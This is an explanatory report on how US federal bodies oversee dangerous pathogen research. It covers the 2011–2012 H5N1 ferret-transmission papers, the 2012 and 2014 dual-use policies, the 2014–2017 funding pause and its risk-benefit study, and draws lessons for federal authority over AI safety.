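# What US Oversight of Dangerous Pathogen Research Teaches About Federal Authority over AI Safety

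## Who oversees dangerous pathogen research, and what each body can do

In the United States, several federal bodies share oversight of research on dangerous pathogens (viruses, bacteria and other agents that cause disease). Some fund the research. One program regulates certain organisms regardless of who funds the work, two White House offices make policy for the whole government, and an advisory board gives opinions. Because oversight is divided, each change of policy has again raised the question of who can see, judge and stop risky work. The question matters for artificial intelligence because private companies build most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. A federal rule that binds only recipients of federal money would not cover much of what these companies do.

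The current debate began in 2011 with two bird flu projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research. The government paused funding for some experiments in 2014, set up a new review in 2017, rewrote the rules in 2024 and, on July 20, 2026, barred federal funding for the class of work it considers most dangerous. Each step changed definitions and procedures, but the legal powers behind them changed much less.

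### Dual-use research and gain-of-function research

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but its results could cause harm. For example, a study of how long a virus survives in indoor air can help a hospital protect its patients and could also help someone deliberately infect them.

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is a much smaller category. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes it in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) as life-science research reasonably expected to produce knowledge, products or technologies that could be directly misused to pose a serious threat to health, safety or national security. An experiment showing how a deadly bacterium could become resistant to the drugs that treat it would qualify. Federal policies from 2012 and 2014 were narrower in practice, calling for an assessment only when the work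 involved one of 15 named agents and toxins and fell under a listed type of experiment.

*Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a Congressional Research Service report, applies the term "gain of function" to any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Such mutations happen in nature all the time. Influenza viruses, for example, change as they copy themselves, which is one reason people catch flu more than once. Scientists also make these changes on purpose, for example to help a microbe clean up polluted soil. The public dispute is only about research that makes pathogens more transmissible or more harmful, such as altering a bird flu virus so that it spreads between mammals.

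The definition of dangerous research determines which projects get reviewed. The Congressional Research Service warns that a broad definition covers harmless work on health or energy, while researchers can avoid a narrow one by how they describe their projects. The 2017 rules used the term "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". A potential pandemic pathogen is one likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause significant illness or death, and it counts as enhanced once someone has increased its transmissibility or virulence. Pathogens found in nature did not count as enhanced, whatever their pandemic potential. The July 2026 rules use "dangerous gain-of-function research" (DGOF), which covers work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or substantially risks any of seven outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. GAO found the official terms so unstable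 that it wrote its own definition for *High Risk Research* (2026).

### The funders and the department above them

NIH's power over pathogen research comes from the funding it provides. One of its 27 institutes and centers, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, handles most of the work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. According to GAO, NIH attaches terms to each award, requires periodic progress reports, and can add biosafety conditions to later awards if a report reveals a new risk. NIH can also suspend funding, as it did in June 2025 for projects involving dangerous gain-of-function research, following an executive order issued in May. Its notice of July 28, 2026, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, kept the flagged projects on hold until the agency had settled its own requirements under the new policy.

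NIH cites biosafety standards in its grant policy, but GAO found that it does not check whether grantees meet them. NIH also requires grantees to follow the rules on listed pathogens, but relies on another agency to check that they do. Because NIH carries out pathogen research in its own laboratories as well, it may choose, fund and oversee the same project.

NIH is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which has three other agencies that fund or conduct pathogen research. HHS did not have the final say on its agencies' riskiest grants. From 2017, it reviewed proposals that its agencies referred to it, but the funding agency could decline its recommendation. HHS officials told GAO that this limit arose because the National Security Council determined, during the drafting of the 2017 guidance, that only the funding agency could decide on an award and set its conditions.

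The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), now in force, keeps the same division. Funding agencies may not support DGOF. For proposals that come close to the definition, the policy provides for a single government-wide review body, to be created by October 2026. That body, too, makes recommendations to the funding agency.

### How the Select Agent Program works

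The Federal Select Agent Program is the part of the system that does not depend on grants. Congress created its present legal basis in 2002, requiring HHS and the Department of Agriculture each to keep a list of dangerous biological agents and toxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), an HHS agency, manages the list of threats to people, and the Agriculture Department manages the list of threats to animals and plants. They share responsibility for agents that fall into both categories. The lists must be reviewed and republished at least every two years.

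To decide what belongs on the human list, CDC weighs how exposure to an agent affects a person's health, how contagious the agent is, how it spreads, and whether effective treatments and vaccines exist. It may also consider other criteria, including the needs of children. The list contains specific organisms and sometimes specific strains. At the time of GAO's 2023 report, it included the Ebola virus and the influenza strain that caused the 1918 pandemic. It also included the branch of the mpox virus that kills about one in ten people it infects, but not the milder branch that caused the 2022 outbreak.

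An institution that wants to keep a listed agent must first register. It tells the program which laboratories will hold the agent and what work each will do. It also draws up plans for safety, security and incident response, which the responsible agency reviews and certifies. Staff who handle the agent must pass a background check, and inspectors visit periodically. Even a clinic that finds a listed agent in a patient's sample must report it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the program oversaw 226 institutions and 8,599 individuals as of its 2023 annual report. The HHS Inspector General can investigate violations and impose civil penalties on institutions or individuals.

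These duties depend on which pathogen an institution holds, regardless of who funds it, so a company that has never applied for a federal grant must register like any university. GAO found no other HHS oversight that covers privately funded institutions. The program's weakness is that it covers only listed pathogens, however risky an experiment with an unlisted one may be.

### The White House offices

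The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and writes most of the government-wide policy in this field. It announced the 2014 pause and issued both the 2017 guidance and the 2024 policy. The National Security Council, the president's staff for security matters, works with OSTP to coordinate the departments. Neither office awards the grants or inspects the laboratories. Their policies reach scientists when a department writes them into its funding terms, which it may do slowly or not at all. The 2017 guidance recommended that departments set up their own reviews, and the Congressional Research Service found that only HHS published one, but HHS was also the only department that reported funding such research.

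The 2026 policy gives the White House more control. The Executive Office of the President must approve every agency's plan for carrying out the policy, and OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget may audit the declarations that researchers make about their proposals. The executive order of May 2025 had already told OSTP to develop a strategy for research without federal funding, which earlier policies did not cover, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. It is unclear whether the White House has the staff for this work. In September 2026 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*, which urged the president to restore the White House's capacity for biodefense.

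### The advisory board

Outside experts take part in oversight through the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which HHS must maintain by law. Its section of the U.S. Code limits it to giving federal agencies technical advice, guidance and recommendations. The HHS secretary appoints up to 25 voting members from fields such as virology, law enforcement and scientific publishing.

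In practice, the board depends on the agency whose grants it may have to discuss. Under the charter on NIH's page for the board, an NIH employee calls or approves every meeting and approves every agenda. The charter budgets for a fifth of one staff member's time, and the board is expected to meet about three times a year, but its calendar has long gaps, including one from November 2012 to October 2014. During that gap, NIH replaced nearly half the members by email. Begley and Morgan (2014) reported the complaint that the board had not met in years, while an NIH spokeswoman called the turnover routine.

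The board has shrunk recently. NIH's page lists five voting members and no meeting after November 2024. The charter posted there was filed in April 2024 and was to expire after two years unless the department renewed it. The board's latest assignment was to find ways to limit the risks of AI models and other software that could help design pathogens. That assignment was tied to the 2024 policy, which the government has since replaced. The 2026 policy requires OSTP to convene an interagency group to monitor the same field.

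### Local biosafety committees

The most local oversight comes from institutional biosafety committees, which universities and other research institutions set up themselves to review experiments. They exist because NIH requires institutions that receive its awards to follow its guidelines on genetically altered material. The requirement covers the whole institution, including projects that NIH does not fund. Researchers who plan to deliberately transfer drug resistance to bacteria may also need prior approval from the NIH director.

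NIH learns of accidents through the same channel. Institutions must report significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses within thirty days, and certain exposures immediately, according to a comparison of NIH's current and proposed rules (NIH, 2026). These committees can know a laboratory far better than an official in Washington does, but their members are often colleagues of the people they review. The Congressional Research Service reports that local programs vary widely in expertise, resources and safety culture.

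In August 2026 NIH proposed a draft policy (*Request for Comment*, 2026) that would extend the rules from genetically altered material to biohazards in general, strengthen the committees and reduce the requirements for low-risk work. The policy would still bind only institutions that take NIH support.

| Body | Legal basis | Reach | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Terms of its grants and contracts | Institutions that accept its money | Pausing, withholding or ending funds |
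| HHS, as the department above NIH | Supervision of its agencies; 2017 framework for department-level review | Proposals that its funding agencies referred | None within the review, which produced recommendations |
| Select Agent Program (CDC and Agriculture Department) | Acts of Congress, 2002 | Anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a listed agent or toxin | Civil penalties |
| OSTP and National Security Council | Presidential direction, including the May 2025 order | Federal agencies, and researchers through those agencies' funding | None directly on a researcher |
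| NSABB | Act of Congress that requires the board and limits it to advice | Federal agencies that want its advice | None |
| Local biosafety committees | NIH guidelines, as a condition of awards | Institutions with NIH support, including their privately funded projects | Local review; NIH can act against the institution's funds |

### What happens when someone refuses

The sanctions in the table rest on three kinds of power, and refusal is the best test of how they differ.

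Statutory requirements apply even to laboratories that give up their federal grants. For example, any laboratory that holds a listed agent without registering breaks the law. But officials can act only as far as Congress has authorized them to. In a footnote to the 2026 policy, the government acknowledges that stopping all DGOF by all U.S. entities would take further legislation.

A researcher who rejects a funding condition loses the money but may continue the work with other funding unless another law forbids it. Universities that depend on federal grants have little choice but to accept the terms, and the government has increased the penalties for violating them. Under the 2026 policy, violators may immediately lose their current funding and remain ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Recipients must also confirm that compliance is material to the government's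 decision to pay them. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue over money obtained by deception, so lying on the form can violate a statute as well as a funding condition. These rules don't apply to institutions that receive no federal money, but the government "strongly encouraged" them to adopt equivalent procedures and warned that failing to do so might count against them if they ever applied for funds.

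Unlike an order, advice leaves an agency free to decide whether and when to act, and the agency can ignore it for years without penalty. In 2023 GAO asked HHS to clarify which proposals needed department-level review and to tell the public more about how the review worked. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and according to GAO it had not made either change by December 2025. But HHS and other departments had carried out all but nine of the 58 recommendations GAO had made to them over the previous decade on the safety and security of pathogen research.

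Advice can also gain force when a body with authority requires or recommends it. CDC and NIH publish a laboratory safety manual that describes four levels of containment, from basic precautions to the measures for the deadliest agents. The manual itself is advisory, but some agencies make following it a condition of their grants, so it contractually binds the laboratories they fund while it may be only a suggestion for others. The Select Agent Program also recommends it to institutions writing the safety plans that the law requires.

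### Five elements of effective oversight

GAO has a standard for judging arrangements like these. It applied the standard to nuclear safety in 2008 and extended it to high-containment laboratories in 2017, and it uses it in fields where accidents are unlikely but could do great and widespread damage. In GAO's account, effective oversight has five elements:

- Ability to perform reviews: the overseer can examine the work and knows enough to tell whether it meets the requirements.
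- Transparency: the people whom the work most affects can get the key information about it.
- Technical expertise: the overseer has enough qualified staff to make sound judgments about safety and security.
- Independence: the overseer is structurally separate from those it oversees.
- Enforcement authority: the overseer has clear and sufficient power to make them comply.

GAO wrote these elements for a single overseeing organization, but in pathogen research they are split among different bodies, and one body's strength does not make up for another's weakness. NIH has the expertise and can enforce rules on its grantees, but it funds and conducts the research it oversees. The NSABB can offer outside judgment, but it cannot make anyone comply, and NIH controls when it meets. The Select Agent Program comes closest to having all the elements. It has inspectors, its rules have legal force, and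 it does not fund the research it oversees, but it covers only the organisms on its list.

The five elements also don't cover whether anyone assesses the field as a whole. In 2009 GAO separately recommended that the National Security Advisor name one entity to evaluate the country's government, university and private high-containment laboratories as a group. The White House disagreed in 2012, and GAO repeated the recommendation in 2023. As of December 2025, nobody had acted on it.

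## The 2011–2012 bird flu papers: advice sought after the work was done

The first major test of this divided system came in the fall of 2011, when two NIH-funded teams submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*. Both teams had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. The NSABB did not see the papers until they were ready to publish.

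H5N1 rarely infects people, but it has killed more than half of those known to have caught it. At an April 2012 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012), Senator Susan Collins cited the World Health Organization's (WHO) count of 339 deaths in 576 human cases since 2003. Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity center at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, said that seasonal flu infects 10 to 20 percent of the world's population each year. If H5N1 spread that widely and stayed as deadly, he said, it would put hundreds of millions of lives at risk, and a virus a hundred times less lethal would still threaten millions. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had funded both teams, argued that flu viruses were already changing in nature and that scientists had to anticipate where those changes could lead.

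### How the papers reached the board

Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who sat on the board, wrote in *H5N1* (2014) that the White House National Security Staff saw the manuscripts and took its concerns to HHS, which asked the board for advice. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, told the Senate committee that the papers arrived in October 2011 on a very tight timeline and that the review took an enormous number of hours.

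In 2007 the board had proposed a framework for identifying dual-use research of concern while scientists were still designing it. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, a study of how officials handled such work, reports that the government had still not officially responded to the proposal in late 2011. Ehrlich argues that the flu research clearly fell within the framework's categories from early on and that someone should have considered the danger while the work was being designed, reviewed for funding and carried out.

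In March 2012 the board concluded that both teams had worked under rigorous biosafety conditions and noted that the Select Agent Program's oversight included inspections. Inspectors could assess whether a laboratory would contain the virus, but they had no say over who could read the methods for making it. As the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) explains, the laws behind the program contain no rules on publishing results.

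### The first recommendation

The board voted in November 2011. *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (Keim, 2012) reports that members unanimously opposed full publication but split over the alternative of printing the papers with key elements removed. On December 20, NIH announced the board's advice that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. HHS agreed and passed the advice on as a non-binding request, and both journals held the papers back.

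Twenty-two board members explained their reasoning the next month in a statement in *Science*, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They accepted that the work had value, because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals and governments could now prepare for that. But they judged that the potential harm from full publication was unusually large and outweighed the benefit. They called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and said they had also weighed the precedent it would set.

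### Why the details were hard to withhold

The board's compromise depended on giving the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, but no system for doing so existed. In February 2012, WHO brought 22 people to Geneva to look for one. They had to consider who would qualify, which organization would decide, how the details would travel securely, and whether recipients in many countries could keep them confidential. Some participants also said that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the editors had removed, because the methods were not new. The group concluded that redaction was not viable for these two papers. Its account of the obstacles carries more weight than its preference for full disclosure, because it included people directly involved in the research and WHO had asked it to find practical solutions and leave the wider debate aside.

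American law made selective sharing even harder. The National Academies trace the main rule to a 1985 presidential directive, which left classification as the way to restrict federally funded basic research. The government can generally classify only information that it owns, controls or has commissioned, and it may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security. If an agency kept the unclassified details on file to distribute them, the public could request them under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency would need a specific exemption to refuse.

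Export law can also require a license before someone gives non-public technical information to a foreigner, even one working in an American laboratory. If an agency decided that part of a paper should not leave the country, that part could fall under these rules. Many of the health officials with the strongest case for seeing the withheld details worked in countries where H5N1 was circulating, so sending them the details could have required a license.

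Withholding the findings also posed a diplomatic problem. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO's member states had agreed that countries would share flu samples and receive some of the benefits. Both teams had obtained their samples through WHO's network. If the United States withheld the findings, the countries that supplied the viruses could reasonably ask what they had gained from cooperating.

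### The reversal in March 2012

On March 29 and 30, the board met in closed session to consider revised versions of the papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that members voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific clarification.

The two sides disagreed about what Fouchier had made. The majority did not think the altered viruses in the papers were both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so it saw little prospect of misuse in the near term. The minority thought Fouchier's virus appeared to be as harmful as the strain it came from and that the paper would directly help someone who wanted to misuse it. The minority was less concerned about Kawaoka's work because his team used less virulent strains. Keim told the Senate committee that some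 of the data were not definitive because the teams had used few ferrets.

They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the findings to help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses and choose strains for vaccines. The minority replied that viruses in nature might evolve differently and that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. Inglesby likewise told the senators that laboratories analyzed very few bird flu samples in real time and that officials would cull an infected flock whatever mutations they found. Fauci objected that NIH would fund little research if every project had to produce quick benefits. Inglesby agreed about research in general, but said that supporters of this work had promised urgent practical benefits and had not made a compelling case for them. The minority had the better argument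 about short-term benefits, since the majority itself wrote that its ideas about surveillance needed more research to confirm them.

The board's options had changed since November, as well as the evidence. Maher reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that officials had effectively ruled out redaction, so members had to choose between full publication and none. Members also heard a classified briefing from intelligence officials. Keim says it left many of them with the impression that publishing the papers would not appreciably raise the risk of misuse, and that withholding them would probably have undesirable political consequences. The vote therefore doesn't show that twelve members had stopped worrying about the details. Keim described the majority as still troubled by the research, and the full board urged the government to build a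 secure way of sharing sensitive findings before the next case arose.

The HHS secretary and the NIH director accepted the recommendations on April 20. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### The dispute over how NIH ran the meeting

The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained about the meeting in an April letter to NIH that someone leaked. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) reports its contents; Osterholm directs the University of Minnesota center that publishes the outlet. He wrote that NIH had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", though he did not suggest a sinister motive. He said that the experts who spoke about how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, and that nobody from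 frontline surveillance tested the claim that publication would help. He called the security briefing incomplete and useless, partly because it ignored the risk that careless researchers would copy the experiments in poorly protected laboratories.

Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for science policy, rejected the charge point by point in a letter summarized in CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She said that members had received a draft agenda eight days before the meeting and that Osterholm had not commented on it. She named an Agriculture Department official and a WHO official as the surveillance experts present, and said that many members had found the briefing thorough. Osterholm said he had recommended independent experts whom NIH did not invite, but Patterson said NIH had received no such suggestions.

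Keim's answers to the Senate committee support part of the complaint. He agreed that the witness list was biased, since the main speakers were the two authors and a collaborator, all of whom wanted the work published. He did not think this had misled the board, whose members judge other scientists' claims for a living and had questioned Fouchier for more than two hours. He was less confident about the intelligence briefing, which he believed had greatly affected the board's decisions. Most members were academics who could not examine the evidence behind it and "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith". This is a more serious weakness than the choice of speakers, because the members' scientific expertise did not help them check the assessment.

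### The Dutch export license

Fouchier worked in Rotterdam, so Dutch law applied to him as well. On March 7, the Dutch health minister told parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required an export permit, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). Slides posted by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021), describe the permit as the only instrument the government thought it had. Fouchier at first said he would submit the paper without one, but he later applied under protest. Submitting without a permit could have brought him up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

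The Dutch government granted the license in April 2012. Its reasons included the NSABB's advice and the US government's decision to follow it, according to the announcement quoted in CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*. An American board with no power over any journal had thus influenced a binding decision in another country.

Erasmus went to court to challenge the principle that scientists need an export license to publish. A district court sided with the government in September 2013, but an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in mid-2015 without deciding whether the government had been right. It held that the lower court should not have ruled at all, because Fouchier had already applied for and received the license. The Netherlands had a legal power that the United States lacked, but that power came from a trade rule, and officials used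 it only after the paper was written.

### The researchers' voluntary pause

On January 20, 2012, between the board's two recommendations, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced that they would stop some of their work for 60 days. The pause covered experiments to make highly pathogenic bird flu more transmissible in mammals and any work with the H5N1 viruses that already spread between ferrets. Other H5N1 research continued. The scientists wanted time for an international discussion of how to do such work safely and communicate it. NIH, CDC and other federal agencies that did or funded this research said they would observe the pause too.

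The 60-day pause lasted a year. In February the WHO group asked for it to continue until authorities had settled the safety conditions for further work. Fauci told the Senate committee in April that he had encouraged the researchers to stop and supported an extension. He linked the end of the pause to progress in implementing a new federal policy, but stressed that the decision belonged to the scientists.

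Forty researchers declared the pause over in January 2013, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research*. They argued in a public letter that the pause had served its purpose because they had explained the benefits and safeguards, governments had had time to review their rules, and some countries were ready for the work to resume. They asked colleagues to wait where authorities had not yet decided on conditions for the work, including in the United States and on US-funded projects abroad.

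HHS set its conditions the next month, when it began special reviews of funding requests for experiments that could make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. The National Academies note that one criterion was whether researchers expected to share the results broadly. In 2012, no one had resolved how to handle results that were too dangerous to publish. HHS now considered that problem before funding an experiment, and the prospect of such results counted against funding it. But the reviews covered only H5N1.

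### The dual-use policies of 2012 and 2014

The broader response was the DURC policy that the White House issued on March 29, 2012, during the board's second meeting. It told federal agencies to search the life-science research they conducted or funded, including new proposals and progress reports, for projects that met two tests. The first was the use of one of the 15 named agents and toxins, among them highly pathogenic bird flu, the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, Ebola virus, and the organisms that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox. The second was that the work produced, or could reasonably be expected to produce, at least one of seven effects:

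- making the agent or toxin more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccination against it without a clinical or agricultural reason
- making it resist useful treatments or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- changing the hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a host population more susceptible to it
- recreating a listed agent that no longer exists in nature

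A project that met both tests counted as DURC only if the agency decided that it also fit the general definition. The agency then weighed the risks and benefits and worked out a plan with the researcher or institution. The plan could change the experiment's design, add safety measures or settle in advance how to communicate the results. If those steps were not enough, the agency could request voluntary redaction, classify the work, or refuse or end funding. For projects already under way, it could try to change the terms of the grant, and if that failed, it could only ask for cooperation.

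Fauci reported that in the first search his institute had identified 10 DURC projects, seven of them on influenza, among 381 outside grants and contracts, and none among 404 projects in its own laboratories. These figures suggest that the policy would not burden many scientists, but they can't show whether it was identifying the right projects. The board had first recommended redaction for the H5N1 papers, but by 2017, according to the National Academies, no agency had reported using voluntary redaction for a DURC project under the policy.

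In 2014 the government added a policy for universities and other institutions that received federal life-science funding. Researchers had to help identify possible DURC, and each institution needed a review body to assess the work, write a plan to manage its risks, check that researchers followed it, and report to the funding agency. This gave the first review to people much closer to the laboratory, who could follow an experiment as it changed.

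Both policies still depended on the same list of 15 entries, all of which the Select Agent Program already regulated. The policies therefore added review only for organisms already covered by that program. The list contained no coronavirus, although Inglesby told the senators that laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and China had accidentally infected themselves with the SARS coronavirus about nine years earlier. When the government paused funding for certain gain-of-function research in October 2014, it named the SARS and MERS coronaviruses alongside influenza.

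Thousands of researchers can apply a list without guessing what an official will think, and it spares most of them extra paperwork. Keim and Inglesby both warned that heavy regulation could damage useful science. Daniel Gerstein, then a senior science official at the Department of Homeland Security, preferred judgment to fixed lines, because once the government draws a line, "somebody is going to figure out a way to cross it". His department used both, sorting about 225 projects a year by several criteria, including listed agents, types of experiment and compliance with arms control treaties.

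### What an earlier review could have changed

Before NIH funded the experiments, it could have asked for a safer design, set terms for publication or declined to pay. By the time the board saw the papers, the viruses existed and the only question left was who would read about them. Gerstein told the Senate committee about a simple alternative. His department's research contracts typically let it object to publication, and the researcher accepts that term before the work starts. Such a clause would not have solved the problem of sharing details with foreign health officials, but it would have given NIH a say over publication without relying on two journals to cooperate voluntarily.

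Early review is limited because reviewers must judge an experiment before anyone knows the result, so the 2012 policy also required agencies to examine progress reports. But the H5N1 teams were studying how the virus might become transmissible, so a reviewer could have seen the concern without knowing whether they would succeed.

The board's dependence on others mattered more in 2011 and 2012 than its lack of legal power. HHS accepted its advice both times, and the journals waited. But the board could not create the sharing system that its first recommendation required, and NIH arranged the meeting at which the board changed its mind. When asked whether the board would help the White House oversee the new policy, Keim said that it did whatever the administration asked "and we do not do anything they do not".

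Ehrlich concluded that a presidential commission should replace the board, with its own staff and budget and the power to call meetings. The agency that funded a project has a stake in seeing the results published, so it would have only a limited part in the commission's discussion of that project. Ehrlich left open whether the commission's advice should bind agencies and how anyone would enforce it. The government instead narrowed the board's role in April 2012, when, according to the National Academies, a new charter removed its task of reviewing and giving guidance on specific experiments.

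## The 2014–2017 funding pause and why it was lifted

Two accidents at federal laboratories in 2014 led the government to reconsider whether it should pay for such experiments. In June, CDC staff sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, wrongly believing that an earlier procedure had killed them. GAO reports that the mistake may have exposed many workers to a highly virulent strain. In July, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), another HHS agency, found vials of live smallpox virus in a laboratory cold room rather than a secure repository.

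Neither accident involved gain-of-function research. At CDC a method for killing bacteria had failed, and at FDA dangerous material had sat unnoticed in storage. Better testing of treated samples and better inventories would have dealt with these failures directly. The government began a wider review of laboratory safety, but it also stopped new funding for certain experiments on flu viruses and coronaviruses. In answers to common questions that November, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that it had stopped the funding because the accidents had made officials reassess the risks and benefits of supporting such work.

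It was reasonable, up to a point, to connect the accidents with the flu experiments. If CDC staff could mistake live anthrax for dead, a university laboratory could make a similar mistake with an enhanced flu virus, and flu, unlike anthrax, spreads easily from person to person. But the accidents did not show how often flu laboratories infect their staff or how useful the disputed experiments were. The government planned to study the risks and benefits during the pause.

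### What the pause covered

On October 17, 2014, the U.S. government paused new funding for projects reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. The pause applied to all influenza viruses, including seasonal strains. Researchers could still study and test viruses found in nature, unless they expected the tests to make a virus more harmful or transmissible. Computer modeling, routine flu surveillance, and experiments with isolated genes that produced no infectious virus could also continue.

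Because the pause was a funding condition, it affected researchers differently depending on who paid them and how. Agencies stopped covered work under their contracts, but only asked researchers with existing grants or no federal funding to stop. Grantees eventually had to decide whether to stop, because the pause also applied to continuation funding, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

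NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause. The Congressional Research Service reports that NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions. NIH then reviewed the experiments in detail with the researchers, so the number of projects that actually stopped could differ from 18. The head of a funding agency could make a written exception for research that was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. By about December 2014, officials had loosened the pause for a few studies, including some on MERS and influenza, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*.

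Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the announcement surprised many researchers and left many unsure how to proceed. Some apparently stopped more work than they had to. NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016) records a comment by Ryan Ritterson, an analyst who worked on the government's risk study, that many researchers had halted projects because they were concerned the pause might apply.

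People also disagreed about work that continued. The Congressional Research Service describes a later dispute over an NIH-funded study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Researchers put spike proteins from eight coronaviruses into another bat coronavirus. These proteins help a virus attach to the cells it infects. Some critics argue that the pause should have covered the study. Others reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the change did not make it more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that the study did not meet the criteria.

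Officials expected the pause to last less than a year, with six months for the advisory process and another three for the new policy, but it lasted three years and two months.

### How the risk-benefit study worked

The government asked the NSABB to advise on the design of a study of risks and benefits, and then to recommend how agencies should judge proposals for gain-of-function research. The board unanimously approved its *Framework for Risk and Benefit Assessments of GOF Research* in May 2015. NIH had already hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, under a $1.1 million contract. The firm released a 1,001-page draft that December.

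The NIH office that administered the NSABB managed the whole process and supervised Gryphon's work, so NIH, the main funder of the research, oversaw both the evidence and the advisers. The process was still far more open than the board's closed meeting on the bird flu papers. Gryphon published its draft, the National Academies held two public symposia, and critics could address the board.

Gryphon Scientific's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens of Pandemic Potential* (2016) covers laboratory accidents, deliberate acts against a laboratory, misuse of published information, and the benefits of the research. Rocco Casagrande, who led the study, presented the results to the board in January 2016. His *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2016) explains that the team compared modified viruses with the natural strains that laboratories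 already used, rather than trying to calculate the total danger of each experiment. The team also compared the benefits of modifying viruses with those of other research methods.

To estimate the risk from accidents, the team multiplied three quantities: the probability that someone outside containment became infected, the probability that the resulting outbreak escaped local control, and the harm from a global outbreak. For the first, it traced the chains of equipment failures and human errors that could let a virus out. It then modeled how an infection might pass from the first person to a few others and how an outbreak might grow into a pandemic. The team also interviewed laboratory scientists to fill gaps in the published data, such as how often they ran ferret experiments and how many animals they infected.

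The table gives the study's estimates of how likely work with each type of virus was to cause a laboratory-acquired infection, compared with work on seasonal flu. Level 3 containment has stricter safeguards than level 2, including extra respiratory protection for workers.

| Virus | Containment level | Infection probability (seasonal flu = 1) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal influenza | 2 | 1 | – |
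| Pandemic influenza | 3 | 0.10 | 0.07–0.15 |
| Avian influenza | 3 | 0.43, mostly infections of wild birds | 0.21–0.90 |
| SARS coronavirus | 3 | 0.03 | 0.02–0.04 |
| MERS coronavirus | 3 | 0.01 | 0.006–0.02 |

### What the study found

Most accidents, even with the most contagious flu viruses, would not start an outbreak, and most outbreaks would not become pandemics. But the study found that a flu virus would be worse than any known natural strain if it spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 percent of the people it infected. Every other combination of traits the team considered carried less total risk than the natural 1918 flu virus.

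For bird flu, only greater transmissibility raised the risk significantly. Natural strains spread too poorly among people to cause a pandemic, so an experiment that removed this limit could make one possible. The H5N1 teams had been studying this trait. Greater transmissibility also raised the risk from coronaviruses, though SARS needed only a modest increase and MERS a larger one. Casagrande noted that scientists had no animal model of coronavirus transmission at the time, so they could not yet do such experiments.

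The study gave as much weight to theft and sabotage as to accidents. Laboratory workers are covered by health monitoring and isolation procedures, but a member of the public whom someone secretly infected would not be. Such an infection would therefore be much more likely than an accident to start an outbreak, and would match the risk from accidents if it happened only once every 50 to 200 years.

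The team counted publishing a method as an information risk only if the method was still unpublished. Scientists had already published ways to give flu viruses all the traits under study, although some methods were difficult or incomplete, so the team found little remaining risk from new flu papers. More remained unpublished for coronaviruses. The flu finding measures only the risk that another paper would add, so it does not show that the earlier papers were harmless.

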